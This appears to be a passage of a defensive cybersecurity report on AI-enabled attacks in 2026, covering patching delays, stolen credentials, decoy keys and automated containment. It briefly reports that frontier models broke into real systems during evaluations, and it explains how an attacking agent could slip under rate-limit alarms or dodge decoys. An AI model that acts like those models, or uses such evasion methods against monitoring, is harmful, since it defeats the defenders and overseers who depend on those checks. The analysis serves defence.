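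Attackers may need only one usable flaw. If a system has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders might each find 99% of them, with defenders patching all they find. Assuming each flaw is independent of the others, there would still be about a 63% chance that attackers had found at least one flaw the defenders missed. Both sides would have to find about 99.9% of flaws for that chance to fall below 10%. Even then, a company would want layers of defence behind the software.

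### What the model assumes

Garfinkel and Dafoe simplify their version by assuming that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the period, and that each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort until none are left.

If attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better than the table suggests. If both sides find the same 50 flaws, attackers have none left to use. Human researchers seem to rarely find the same flaws, but two companies running similar AI tools on the same program might find many of the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected in 2019 that automation could help defenders in this way.

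New flaws work against the defenders. Lohn thinks AI will almost certainly increase the amount of code and the number of systems to protect. If defenders have reached the 99% level and a new version adds 50 flaws, of which each side has so far found half, 12 or 13 of the new flaws are usable. That raises the product's total from about one to more than 13. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore make their long-run prediction conditional on defenders finding flaws faster than programmers create them.

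The formula also leaves out the order of events. It treats a flaw that both sides find as harmless, but if the attackers find it on Monday and the fix arrives on Friday, they have four days to use it. At the 99% level, both sides find about 98 of the 100 flaws. If the attackers find half of those first, 49 flaws are dangerous for some time, even though the formula counts only one dangerous flaw at the end of the period.

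The two chances don't have to rise together. If defenders find 90% of flaws and attackers find 50%, attackers can use only 5 flaws out of 100, compared with 45 if the percentages are reversed. This is the best argument for giving defenders early access to a frontier model. Defenders who get far enough ahead could largely avoid the peak in the middle of the table.

Nobody knows which row describes real software in 2026, and different products surely belong in different rows. Experts have worked on the core systems of a large cloud provider for years, so these may be far down the table. The medical imaging software in which agents found a zero-day within 11 minutes was probably near the top, where more searching helps attackers most.

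Expert assessments tend to predict that AI will help attackers more at first and defenders more later. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the National Academies describe a near-term advantage for attackers and hope to hasten a later period in which defence scales better. Maschmeyer expects attackers to have a temporary opportunity while defenders are slow to adopt AI, followed by a lasting advantage for defence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, was more worried about the later period. It found that AI had historically helped defenders but warned that more autonomous frontier models could tip the balance towards attackers. None of these forecasts is based on measuring whether attackers or defenders benefit more, so their agreement about the near term adds only a little to the evidence from actual attacks.

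### Why stolen credentials are different

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders eventually win because there are a limited number of flaws and each fix is permanent. Stolen credentials meet neither condition. Staff create new keys and passwords every week, so the supply never runs out, and cancelling one customer's leaked key does not protect any other customer.

Finding a credential also has a different effect from finding a flaw. The owner of a key knows that it exists but doesn't know whether somebody else has a copy, and a company can't cancel every key each time it wonders whether one has been stolen. A stolen key remains useful to the thief until it expires or somebody notices the theft.

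Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and similar tricks for future work, but their example of a ship's missile defence suggests what might happen. Each interceptor the ship fires has some chance of missing. If both sides fire twice as many missiles, twice as many get through, and further investment never turns the balance in the defenders' favour. Phishing may work the same way. If filters and alert staff stop 99% of 1,000 fraudulent messages, 10 succeed. If AI lets criminals send 10,000 equally convincing messages, and the defenders check them all but still stop only 99%, 100 succeed.

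Attackers got in through software flaws in only 6% of the cloud intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, though the share was much higher on Google's cloud platform. Even if AI had removed nearly every flaw from the major cloud products, most of the thefts in Mandiant's cases would still have been possible.

Defenders have better prospects inside a single customer's account. The account has a large but limited number of keys, roles and permissions, and an agent that can read the settings can check all of them. AISI's inexpensive review of its own platform is an example, but somebody has to repeat such a review whenever employees add new accounts or connect another company's software.

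## Finding and repairing software flaws before they are used

The best argument that defenders will recover is that AI will let them remove software flaws faster than attackers can use them. For that to happen, somebody has to find each flaw, confirm it is real, write a fix, test it and release it, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. So far AI has sped up finding and confirming flaws far more than the other steps.

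### Finding and confirming flaws

About 70% of websites run on PHP, a free programming language. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) describes flaws that had been in PHP's core for more than a decade. When a request used up its allotted memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave damaged data behind, and a later request could pick it up. An outsider without a password could use this to run programs on the server or read parts of its memory. Exploiting the flaws meant combining several of them and adapting the attack to each server, which was close to the limit of what human researchers could do. With frontier AI models, the Wiz team built working attacks on several popular website programs in hours.

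A developer saw the first signs of a flaw in PHP in 2024 while repairing something else, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody could show a practical attack, so other flaws took priority. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that outsiders could use the flaw to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's October account of the response. In this case AI mattered most for confirming the suspicion, because the repair could not be put off once an attack was proven possible. The two reports also suggest that people using similar AI tools find the same flaws, which helps defenders if the fix comes before an attack.

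AI has found many flaws in other software too. The Hacker News (2026) lists results from OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, including 34 flaws in the operating system FreeBSD, ten exploitable ones in Apple's Safari browser and one in OpenBSD that was 23 years old. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects. Attackers can download GLM-5.3 and run the same kind of search.

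The number of repairs has also risen. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports figures from Richard Horne, head of the NCSC. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the kernel of Linux, the operating system on most cloud servers, received more than a thousand fixes in October 2026. TechSpot reports that each new kernel version now fixes nearly 2,000 CVEs (flaws numbered in a public catalogue), up from about 500.

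These totals are a poor measure of how much safer Linux has become. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains its stable versions, says in *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* that the recent flaws "really are very minor" and that he sees no real increase in actual bug fixes. Part of the growth may come from people labelling bugs as security flaws when developers were already fixing bugs of that kind. Timing also distorts the counts, and Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Team Publishes 432 CVEs In Two Days* traces one burst in July to a maintainer catching up after six weeks of conferences and holidays.

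### Where the work piles up

Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a developer who sees the reports sent to the Linux kernel's security list. By April 2026 the list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Most of the reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. The list now receives duplicate reports every day, as different people find the same flaws. In Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complains that developers spend their time forwarding such duplicates or replying that someone fixed the bug weeks ago.

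PHP has far fewer people to do this work. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors who published 15 CVEs between July and mid-October and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, couldn't be reproduced or weren't security flaws. That is about seven such reports for every published flaw, and there was still a backlog. AI has made reports much easier to write, but the team still has to check each one, and ruling out a false report takes as long as confirming a real one.

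The team uses a restricted OpenAI model to help test claimed attacks and group reports that have the same cause, but a person decides every case and writes or reviews every patch. In June OpenAI started the Patch the Planet programme to take on more of this work. Its announcement, *Patch the Planet* (2026), concedes that "discovery alone does not protect users" and promises that security engineers will review findings before maintainers see them. This should help the projects that OpenAI accepts, including PHP, but volunteers on other projects still have to sort reports themselves.

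Repair was the slowest part of the PHP case. After the 2024 discovery, the security team drew up several possible fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking older programs, giving attackers a new way to crash servers or forcing changes on many outside developers. The team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, and the work stalled repeatedly over months. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and says the team is moving to majority decisions. A model could have written any of the candidate patches, but the team would still have had to decide whose programs it was acceptable to break.

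Once Calif had shown the danger, people worked on the fix full time and eventually through weekends, but the release still came 71 days after the first report. The release's PHP2Shell fix was incomplete, and PHP had to correct it on 19 November, along with other critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another flaw became public two days after the October release, and PHP needed about four weeks to prepare an update for it (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

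Money would probably shorten these delays more than a better flaw-finding model would. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, notes that bug reports to PHP are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies don't pay for their share of PHP's use.

### How a fix can help attackers

Once a fix is published, attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes suggests that this no longer requires a specialist. Software makers therefore try to prepare their largest users before publishing anything.

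The biggest web hosts received the PHP fixes first. OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan based on the PHP case. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that the plan leaves maintainers to decide who learns of a flaw first. Each extra company they tell can protect its own customers but might also leak the details.

News of the PHP flaws leaked on 20 October, when the two CVE numbers began circulating online. The fixes came out the next day, apparently one day earlier than planned. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attack attempts to 17 October, so somebody knew of the flaws before the leak. Whittaker thinks these attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves.

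No immediate wave of break-ins followed. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 internet addresses by 26 October. A researcher at Perplexity saw 35 attacks succeed against a decoy server he had set up to be easy to attack. Nobody had publicly confirmed a real victim, and the security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement linking an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell. Whittaker credits both the secrecy before release and the difficulty of the attack. That difficulty may not last, because the security firm Trail of Bits has built a version, so far unpublished, that its chief executive says works against ordinary server settings.

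Defenders had much less time with a simpler flaw in cPanel, a program for managing hosted websites. The flaw let outsiders bypass the login page. Censys' *The cPanel Situation Is…* reports that several groups seemed to be exploiting it within 24 hours of its disclosure on 29 April 2026, and that thousands of servers soon showed signs of ransomware. Here, too, the first attackers started before a fix was available. The field notes of rfxn describe 17 days of quiet probing before the disclosure, then a 72-hour surge after someone published working attack code.

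### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which attackers can exploit a flaw on a given system and nobody has fixed it there. Suppose a working attack appears *t* days after the fix comes out, and that half of the remaining unpatched systems install the fix every *h* days. After *s* days, a share 2^(−*s*/*h*) of the systems is still unpatched. Adding up that share for every day from *t* onwards gives the average exposure per system:

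average exposure = 2^(−*t*/*h*) × *h* / ln 2

If the attack appears two days after the fix is released and half of the remaining unpatched systems install the fix every 20 days, the average system is exposed for about 27 days. Shortening that 20-day interval to two days reduces the average exposure to 1.4 days.

Measured speeds are worse than either example. The median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. The median time to install a patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to Channel Insider's *Dataminr*, which cites data from Verizon and CrowdStrike. If patching follows the formula, that median is *h*.

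| Case | Attack appears after | Half of the rest patched every | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow patching, invented figures | 2 days | 20 days | 27 days |
| Fast patching, invented figures | 2 days | 2 days | 1.4 days |
| Earlier measured medians | 8.5 days | 32 days | 38 days |
| Later measured medians | 5 days | 43 days | 57 days |

Most of the increase from 38 days to 57 comes from slower patching. Faster attacks alone would have raised the average to 41 days, and slower patching alone to 54. The totals are rough because the two pairs of medians cover different flaws and periods. A flaw is added to the US list only after someone notices an attack, so attacks start sooner than the medians suggest.

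Dataminr, which made the patching comparison, makes the gap look even larger by comparing those 43 days with an average "breakout time" of 29 minutes. But breakout time measures how quickly an intruder who is already inside moves to another machine, not how long attackers need to exploit a new fix.

When attacks begin before a fix is released, as with PHP and cPanel, every system is exposed until the release. The average exposure is then the number of days from the first attacks to the release, plus *h*/ln 2, where *h* is the number of days it takes to patch half of the remaining systems. If attacks began four days before the release, as in the PHP case, the average would be about seven days if *h* were two days and 66 days if *h* were 43.

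The formula underestimates how long the last systems stay unpatched. SANS Internet Storm Center tracked several older flaws and found that the number of vulnerable systems usually fell in a roughly straight line and then levelled off. The sharper drops came when owners retired old machines, not when they patched faster. If a fifth of systems never install a fix and the rest patch at the fast rate in the table, average exposure over the first year is about 74 days instead of 1.4, and almost all of it falls on the unpatched fifth.

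Some of those systems have no fix to install. PHP 8.1 and older versions received no official fix for PHP2Shell, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?*, an earlier survey of 316,500 WordPress sites that revealed their PHP versions, found only about 30% on a current patch. The most common version was 7.4, which lost support in 2022. Sites that reveal their versions may be less carefully run than others, but Trovato et al. (2026) examined six widely used products and also found that many servers on the internet run software that no longer gets security updates. The owners of these servers have to move to a newer version, which can break a website that nobody has updated for years.

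### Who installs the fix

A provider that runs PHP for its customers can try the fix on a few machines, watch for errors and then install it on the rest. If something breaks, the provider can go back to the old version.

A cloud provider can't install a PHP fix on a machine that a customer rents and manages, because the provider normally has no login to the customer's operating system and can't tell whether a new PHP version would break the customer's shop or booking page. The customer has to know that it runs PHP, find every copy, including those inside containers, and test and install the fix on each. If a contractor set up the machine years ago, perhaps nobody at the company knows how to do this.

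Providers can still give such customers some time to patch. Tzadik and colleagues thank Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and others for preparing temporary protections for customers who could not patch PHP immediately. For example, a filter in front of a website can block requests that look like a known attack. But it protects only sites whose traffic passes through it, and an attacker may find a form of the request that it doesn't block.

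The growing number of fixes makes it harder for customers to keep up. Nobody at an ordinary company can judge a thousand kernel fixes a month one by one, and the maintainer behind the July burst told users they had better update constantly. That means more restarts and an occasional broken program, which many organisations still don't accept. According to Martin, the NCSC's annual report found that even state-linked groups often got in through flaws that could have been patched some time before.

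When Horne presented that report on 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found. This supports the hopeful argument a little, since AI was uncovering flaws faster than attackers were using them. It may also mean that attackers did not need new flaws while old passwords and settings still worked, as they did in most of the ARTEX attacks.

### New flaws in AI-written code

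One objection to the hopeful argument is that AI also lets people write much more code, which brings new flaws. Suppose human reviewers of a large product miss 50 new flaws a month, and its developers later find and remove 60 a month. The total falls by ten a month. If AI triples the amount of code written each month and the new code is no better than the old, the reviewers miss 150 flaws a month. If the developers still remove 60, the total rises by 90 a month.

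AI can also check new code before anyone uses it. BestHub's *One Bash Script, One Weekend*, which is not a strong source, describes a test of Sashiko, a review tool by the Google researcher Roman Gushchin. On a thousand real patches, the tool caught 53% of the later-confirmed bugs that human reviewers had missed. At that rate, about 70 of the 150 flaws in the example would remain, and the total would still rise by ten a month, because the tool would have to catch 60% to keep the total steady.

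For a large product with paid staff, 60% doesn't seem out of reach. The objection is stronger for the small programs companies now build for themselves with AI. The FBI had already listed applications built by individual departments among the places where ARTEX finds a way in. No software maker issues patches for these programs, outside researchers never look at them, and the person who asked a model to write one may not be able to judge a security report about it. They often run on rented machines or hosting platforms and hold a key to the company's database.

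### Breaches without a software flaw

Repairing flaws could probably prevent more cloud breaches than the 6% of Mandiant's cloud cases that began with a flaw, because attackers also use flaws to steal credentials. The server memory that PHP2Shell exposed can contain passwords, login tokens and keys, including some belonging to other users of the same server. Railway's attacker also used a flaw to read a credential, then did most of the damage with it. An investigator who sees only the later login would record such a case as credential theft, even though a patch would have prevented it. The 6% figure is therefore weak support for the other objection, that attackers rarely need a flaw to reach cloud data.

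Installing a patch late doesn't undo the theft of keys and passwords. If a company fixed PHP a week after attackers had read its server's memory, the server would be safe, but the attackers would still have the database key. The company would have to replace every key and password the server had held, often without knowing whether anyone had copied them.

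## Protecting accounts and containing intrusions

A company that has to replace every key on a server has less work if most of the keys have already expired, and is safer if they never gave access to much. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" involving attack frameworks at US federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Like the NCSC, CISA found that the frameworks use no new techniques, so its advice is mostly familiar, and it recommends using several defences together. The alert gives no figures on how well any of these defences works, so most of the evidence has to come from the intrusions.

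### Keys that expire

A program can get a short-lived key by proving its identity to the cloud provider, usually through the machine it runs on, so nobody has to write a permanent key into program code or a settings file, where an AI agent might later find and use it. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations, and Martin reports that most did so by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

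In the stolen-key case that Wiz investigated, someone tested the key within 30 minutes of the theft. Suppose a key leaks at a random moment in its lifetime and an attacker tests it exactly 30 minutes later.

| Key valid for | Attacker tests it after | Chance it still works | Average time left if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 minutes | 99.99% | About 6 months |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 50% | 15 minutes |
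| 1 hour | 1 minute | 98% | About 30 minutes |

When keys that expire before the test are included, the attacker's average time with a key falls from six months to seven and a half minutes. But an attacker can do a lot in 15 minutes. In the case Sysdig investigated, attackers became administrators in less than ten minutes. If the role behind the key can create other credentials, the attacker can make a permanent key before the first one expires, and they keep any data they have already copied. The last row of the table also shows that faster attackers regain much of the time they lost to the shorter key life.

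Making keys expire quickly helps even less when the thief controls their source, as Qubole's intruder did, and can keep requesting new ones.

Short-lived keys help most against old leaks. Truffle Security found 9,000 working Amazon keys on the internet, and none of them would have been a danger for long if they had expired within an hour. But programmers have to change every program that uses a permanent key, and some suppliers' software may not accept any other kind. Every program also then depends on the service that issues the keys, so an outage there can stop them all.

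### Sign-in that cannot be phished

A code from a phone doesn't protect an employee who types it and a password into a fake sign-in page, because the thief can enter both on the real page seconds later.

A passkey prevents a fake website from stealing an employee's sign-in. The employee's phone or computer holds a secret that it never sends. When the employee signs in, the real website sends a random challenge, and the device uses the secret to sign the challenge together with the website's address. A fake site has a different address, so the device has no passkey for it and the thief gets nothing to reuse. CISA recommends this kind of sign-in and tells organisations to remove older methods. Otherwise, an attacker will look for any old system that still accepts a password.

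Passkeys would have prevented only some of the Mandiant cloud cases that began with voice phishing or stolen credentials. A caller who persuades the help desk to register a new phone gets a working passkey. The criminals who talked employees into authorising a Salesforce export tool didn't need anyone's login, because the employees signed in and granted access themselves. Malware can also steal the token that keeps someone signed in, and programs don't use passkeys.

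Passkeys cause the most trouble when people lose their devices. A company gains little security from them if it sends a new one to anyone who sounds convincing on the phone, but requiring an office visit will sometimes leave an employee unable to work for a day.

### Narrow roles and outside companies' access

The size of the Qubole thefts depended largely on the customers' own settings. Morrow and colleagues think the intruder was opportunistic and read whatever storage each role could reach instead of looking for particular data, so a customer whose role could open only one folder would have lost only that folder.

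In most of the accounts Wiz examined, the customer could have kept the intruder out by deleting a role it no longer used. Deleting unused roles is among the easiest defences. A rule that removes an outside company's access after 90 days without use might occasionally disrupt something like a yearly audit, but an administrator can restore access in minutes.

Customers who still used Qubole could have had Amazon refuse Qubole requests from outside Amazon's network, where Qubole's genuine traffic came from. The intruder's first requests came through a commercial VPN, and most of the later activity came from a rented server at the hosting company OVH. An intruder could get round this restriction by working from machines in Amazon's network, but this one apparently didn't have to. Checking which Qubole identity was used would have been less reliable, because the intruder used two, and one of them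 also carried genuine traffic.

The intruder also read passwords from the services Amazon provides for storing secrets. Developers are right to move passwords out of their code and into such a service, but this gives little protection if the role given to an outside company lets it read them there too.

Even a narrow role must include the access its job requires. A backup program has to read everything it backs up, and an attacker who takes it over can do the same. Somebody also has to work out what each program needs, and if they leave out a permission, nobody may notice until payroll fails at the end of the month. AI could do much of this work by comparing a role's permissions with a year of logs, provided a person checks its proposals before anyone removes permissions.

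### Fewer systems facing the internet

Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, reports that Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues for "defensive minimalism". Roth wants organisations to cut what attackers can reach down to the functions people need for their jobs. AI agents can read even the history of a company's code and archived copies of its website, so a company that deletes a page containing a key also has to cancel the key.

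In the earlier example of a company with 50 entry points, each secure 99% of the time, the chance that at least one was open was about 40%. If the company closes 40 of them, the chance falls to just under 10%. The real gain could be larger, because unused systems are probably also unpatched.

Roth's case rests on argument rather than measurement. The nearest evidence is At-Bay's comparison of businesses with and without their own VPN devices, but the two groups probably differed in other ways too. Staff and suppliers need some way in, so organisations can't take every system off the internet. CISA accepts this and advises other protections for the systems that stay online.

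A cloud account is particularly hard to protect because its administrative interface normally accepts connections from anywhere. A customer can limit the interface to its own network, but then risks locking out its administrators if that network fails.

### Decoys and machine-speed activity

A decoy credential is a key or password that looks genuine but that no employee or program uses. Anyone who tries it is almost certainly an intruder or a curious member of staff. Decoys are well suited to catching AI agents because these agents tend to test whatever they find. Qubole's intruder used a scanning tool to check keys from several customers' accounts in bursts lasting seconds. The tool only checked with Amazon whether each key was valid, which requires no permissions, but one such request using a decoy key is enough to trigger an alarm.

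Exhaustive search is one of an AI agent's main advantages, but it also makes the agent easier to catch with decoy keys. Suppose an intruder finds eight keys, four of which are decoys they cannot recognise. If they test all eight, they are certain to set off an alarm. If they test three at random, they have about a 7% chance of avoiding all the decoys, compared with 50% if they test only one.

Tracebit's test supports this, since every run with decoys set off an alarm. Decoys cost little, but someone has to keep them convincing and make sure no genuine program starts using them. They don't disable the genuine keys found beside them, so a theft may continue if nobody acts on the alarm.

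Speed is another sign of an AI agent. CISA advises organisations to watch for large bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic, since attack frameworks may contact outside services as they work. It also recommends sending logs to a separate system, so that an intruder who takes over the account cannot erase them.

Speed alone can mislead, because a backup or a new software release can produce a burst as fast as the one Elastic found, about 400 requests a second. A good rule therefore compares each account with its own past behaviour. If a payroll program that has read one folder for two years suddenly lists every database, that is suspicious at almost any speed.

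A simple speed limit is also easy to avoid. Suppose an agent needs 10,000 requests to find and copy some data, which takes 25 seconds at 400 requests a second. If the alarm sounds at 100 requests a minute, an agent that makes 99 a minute still finishes in about 1 hour 40 minutes. If it divides the work among eight compromised accounts, each making 99 requests a minute, it needs only 13 minutes. Defenders have to add up the activity of related accounts to notice this. If they can force the whole intrusion down to five requests a minute, it takes more than 33 hours, which gives people time to respond.

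The NCSC has warned that later attacks may be less noisy than today's. If they are, rules that look for bursts of activity will probably lose value first. Decoys should stay useful for longer because they don't rely on the attacker moving quickly, although a patient agent that tests only the most promising key has a fair chance of missing them.

### Suspending accounts automatically

Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a production system offline may still take an hour. By then, attackers as fast as those in Sysdig's case would have had administrator access for 50 minutes.

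CISA advises organisations to decide in advance who may contain an intrusion, to approve and test the actions those people may take, and to rehearse for events such as a compromised identity or a leaked secret. Responders then don't have to wait for approval, but someone still has to read the alert, and may have to be woken to do it. Removing that delay as well requires letting software act without a person.

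A fixed rule, rather than an AI agent, could suspend any account that tries a decoy key, and engineers can test such a rule much more easily than an agent's judgement. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by Australia's cybersecurity agency (ASD's ACSC) with its US, UK, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, advises organisations to consider alternatives to AI agents for repetitive tasks, because the alternatives may carry less risk. An agent is more useful when the evidence is ambiguous, such as a large export at midnight that could be theft or a planned move to a new database.

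Suspending the first stolen key is often not enough, as Sygnia's case showed. An effective response also blocks any temporary credentials, new keys and new users that the thief created with that key, and stops the account from creating more during the investigation.

Whether to act automatically depends on how often the alarm is right and how much a mistake costs. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, acting without waiting for a person pays on average when

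*p* × loss avoided > (1 − *p*) × cost of a mistake

A hypothetical company has 2,000 accounts and a rule that wrongly flags one account in a thousand each day, which produces 730 false alarms a year. If the rule also catches one real intrusion a year, only one alarm in 731 is real. In this example, stopping the intrusion saves $200,000 and each mistaken suspension costs $50 in lost work. The mistakes cost $36,500 a year, so automatic suspension is clearly worthwhile even though the alarm is nearly always wrong. If every alarm instead shut down a production database, at $100,000 a time, the mistakes would cost $73 million a year, far more than the $200,000 saved.

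Given those costs, shutting down the database is worthwhile only if more than a third of the alarms are real. Alarms from a well-kept decoy might meet that threshold, but alarms based on speed alone probably wouldn't.

Attackers can also use automatic suspension against the company. If a few failed logins are enough to suspend an administrator's account, an intruder can lock out the people who would respond to the attack. A sensible company keeps a closely guarded emergency account that the suspension software cannot suspend. The software is a target because it needs power over many accounts, so it should be able to suspend access but not grant it or delete anything.

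### The NCSC's five questions

The table shows how the NCSC's five criteria for judging an automated action, each read in its ordinary sense, apply to a small action and a large one.

| Criterion | Question | Suspending one key | Shutting down a production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many people and systems does the action affect? | The programs that use the key, ideally one | Every application and customer that relies on the database |
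| Impact | How badly does it affect them? | One task stops | Orders, payments or appointments stop |
| Criticality | How much does the organisation depend on what stops? | It depends on the program | Usually a great deal |
| Predictability | Does anyone know beforehand what will happen? | Yes, if there is a record of what uses the key | Only partly, since other systems may fail in turn |
| Reversibility | How fully and quickly can somebody undo it? | Almost fully, within minutes | The database may restart within hours, but lost orders don't return |

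Suspending a key is usually a good candidate for automation, but a company needs good records of which programs use each key to judge how disruptive a suspension would be. If twelve programs share a key and one of them takes payments, suspending it could be almost as disruptive as shutting down the database. Giving each program its own key makes automatic suspension safer and limits what a thief can reach.

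A person should normally decide whether to shut down a database. Software can first take a smaller step, such as cutting off the suspicious account or blocking bulk exports for half an hour, and then call that person. The five criteria measure the harm of acting but not the harm of waiting, which is irreversible once a thief has copied the data. A clinic might therefore approve an automatic shutdown for an archive of old records but not for the system its doctors use during appointments.

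In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes a way to track such decisions. A security team keeps a table with one row for each workflow, recording how much autonomy the AI has, who answers for it and when the permission expires. The team then enforces those limits in its software and gives the AI more freedom as it earns trust. In the example above, the team might give an agent a three-month permission to suspend keys, then count the agent's mistakes before deciding whether to renew it. Naming a responsible person meets Chismon's demand that somebody answer for each action, without requiring that person to be on duty whenever the agent acts. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports similar NCSC guidance on AI agents in general, which tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs.

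Evidence from working security teams is more encouraging about AI that assists people than about AI that acts alone. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Microsoft researchers Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) found that adopting generative AI was associated with a fall of about 30% in the average time to resolve an incident. Teams chose whether to adopt it, so other improvements may explain part of the fall, and Microsoft sells such tools. Even if AI caused the whole fall, a 30% reduction would only shorten an hour-long decision to 42 minutes.

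The agents that worked alone in the Hack The Box matches often disrupted their own services while making repairs. But they were older models, and their task was harder than suspending a key, so the result is a better reason to start with small, reversible actions than to avoid automation.

### The UK's Cyber Shield

The British government plans to build Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical national infrastructure. The director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, described a blueprint for such a system in a lecture on 27 May 2026. SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) reports that the NCSC gave more details on 7 July and asked universities, infrastructure operators and frontier AI developers to take part.

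Under the NCSC's plan, red agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker does, and blue agents would defend against them. Computer Weekly reports that the agents would work together and might not need a person to intervene. The NCSC wants them because it expects attackers to run entire intrusions autonomously before long. The Record reports that this could "overwhelm traditional defenses" and shift the advantage towards attackers.

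Red agents seem easier to introduce, because reporting a weakness changes nothing on a live system. They still need strict limits, because models got into real systems during the summer's evaluations. Blue agents face the difficulties that Chismon described. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists reliable and explainable AI among the plan's requirements. The NCSC intends to publish a research agenda on these problems.

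CPO Magazine reports that the NCSC had not answered questions about when the project would move beyond the blueprint. The plan is for government networks and critical infrastructure, so even if it succeeds, a small company with a badly configured cloud account may see little direct benefit.

### Keeping less data and holding keys apart

If every other defence fails, an intruder can take only the data the company has kept. The largest part of the data stolen from Capital One came from credit card applications submitted between 2005 and early 2019, so some of it was about 14 years old. A shop that keeps one year of orders instead of ten would lose roughly a tenth as many records in the same theft, whether the thief is a person or an AI agent.

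Deleting old data costs little, but companies value it for analysis, and tax or medical rules may require them to keep some of it. Copies also survive in backups, test systems and suppliers' accounts, where an intruder may find records that a company deleted only from its main database.

Encryption can protect stored data, but only if the intruder can't use the key. A clinic could leave appointment times readable and encrypt diagnoses with a key that only its medical records program may use. Someone who stole a storage credential could then copy the whole database but couldn't read the diagnoses.

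Intruders look for ways around encryption. The intruder at Qubole listed customers' encryption keys and read the rules on who could use them. The attacker at Railway used the company's own systems to decrypt customers' variables, and would have needed much longer if those systems had been limited to decrypting a few at a time.

If the service that holds the clinic's key decrypts at most ten records a minute for any account, a thief needs 69 days to read a million of them, and can read only 150 if the stolen credential expires after 15 minutes. The clinic's staff would hardly notice the limit, since a doctor rarely opens ten records in a minute, but a researcher who needs all the records would have to ask for an exception.

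If the cloud provider holds both the encrypted data and the key, a breach of the provider can expose both. In 2023, intruders forged tokens to open the mailboxes of Microsoft's customers. Encryption that Microsoft could not undo would have kept the contents of those emails private. But a provider that can't read the data also can't easily search it, sort it or filter out spam. And if the customer loses the only copy of the key, the data can't be recovered.

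## How long the damaging period may last and who stays exposed

Most of the defences that would have stopped the intrusions of 2026 already exist, so the length of the damaging period depends largely on how quickly organisations adopt them. A transition period is the time between attackers' wide use of a new capability and defenders' full adjustment to it. Breaches per customer per year is a reasonable measure for dating one. The period begins when AI pushes that rate clearly above its earlier trend, and ends when the rate has returned to the trend and stayed there for about a year while attackers are still using AI.

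The breach rate may also stay high, or fall and then rise again with each new generation of models. The table shows invented figures for yearly breaches per 1,000 customers, starting from 20 before attackers had AI.

| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Extra breaches in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing surge | 50 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 55 |
| Lasting rise | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
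| Repeated surges | 50 | 30 | 55 | 30 | 50 | 115 |

In the first year, nobody could tell these patterns apart. After two years, the pattern of repeated surges would look like the quickest recovery, so a government might declare the worst over just before a new model raises the rate again. If the transition began with the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC dates to September 2026, it was only about three months old in early December.

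### The argument that recovery will follow

The claim that AI brings damage first and recovery later has four premises:

1. Attackers adopt new AI tools faster than defenders do.
2. AI tools for defence become good enough to rely on.
3. Most organisations with valuable data install these tools or use services that do.
4. Attackers don't gain a fresh lead with each new model.

Damage is likely to rise and stay high if defensive tools remain unreliable or few organisations install them. If each new model restores the attackers' lead, the damage will come in repeated surges.

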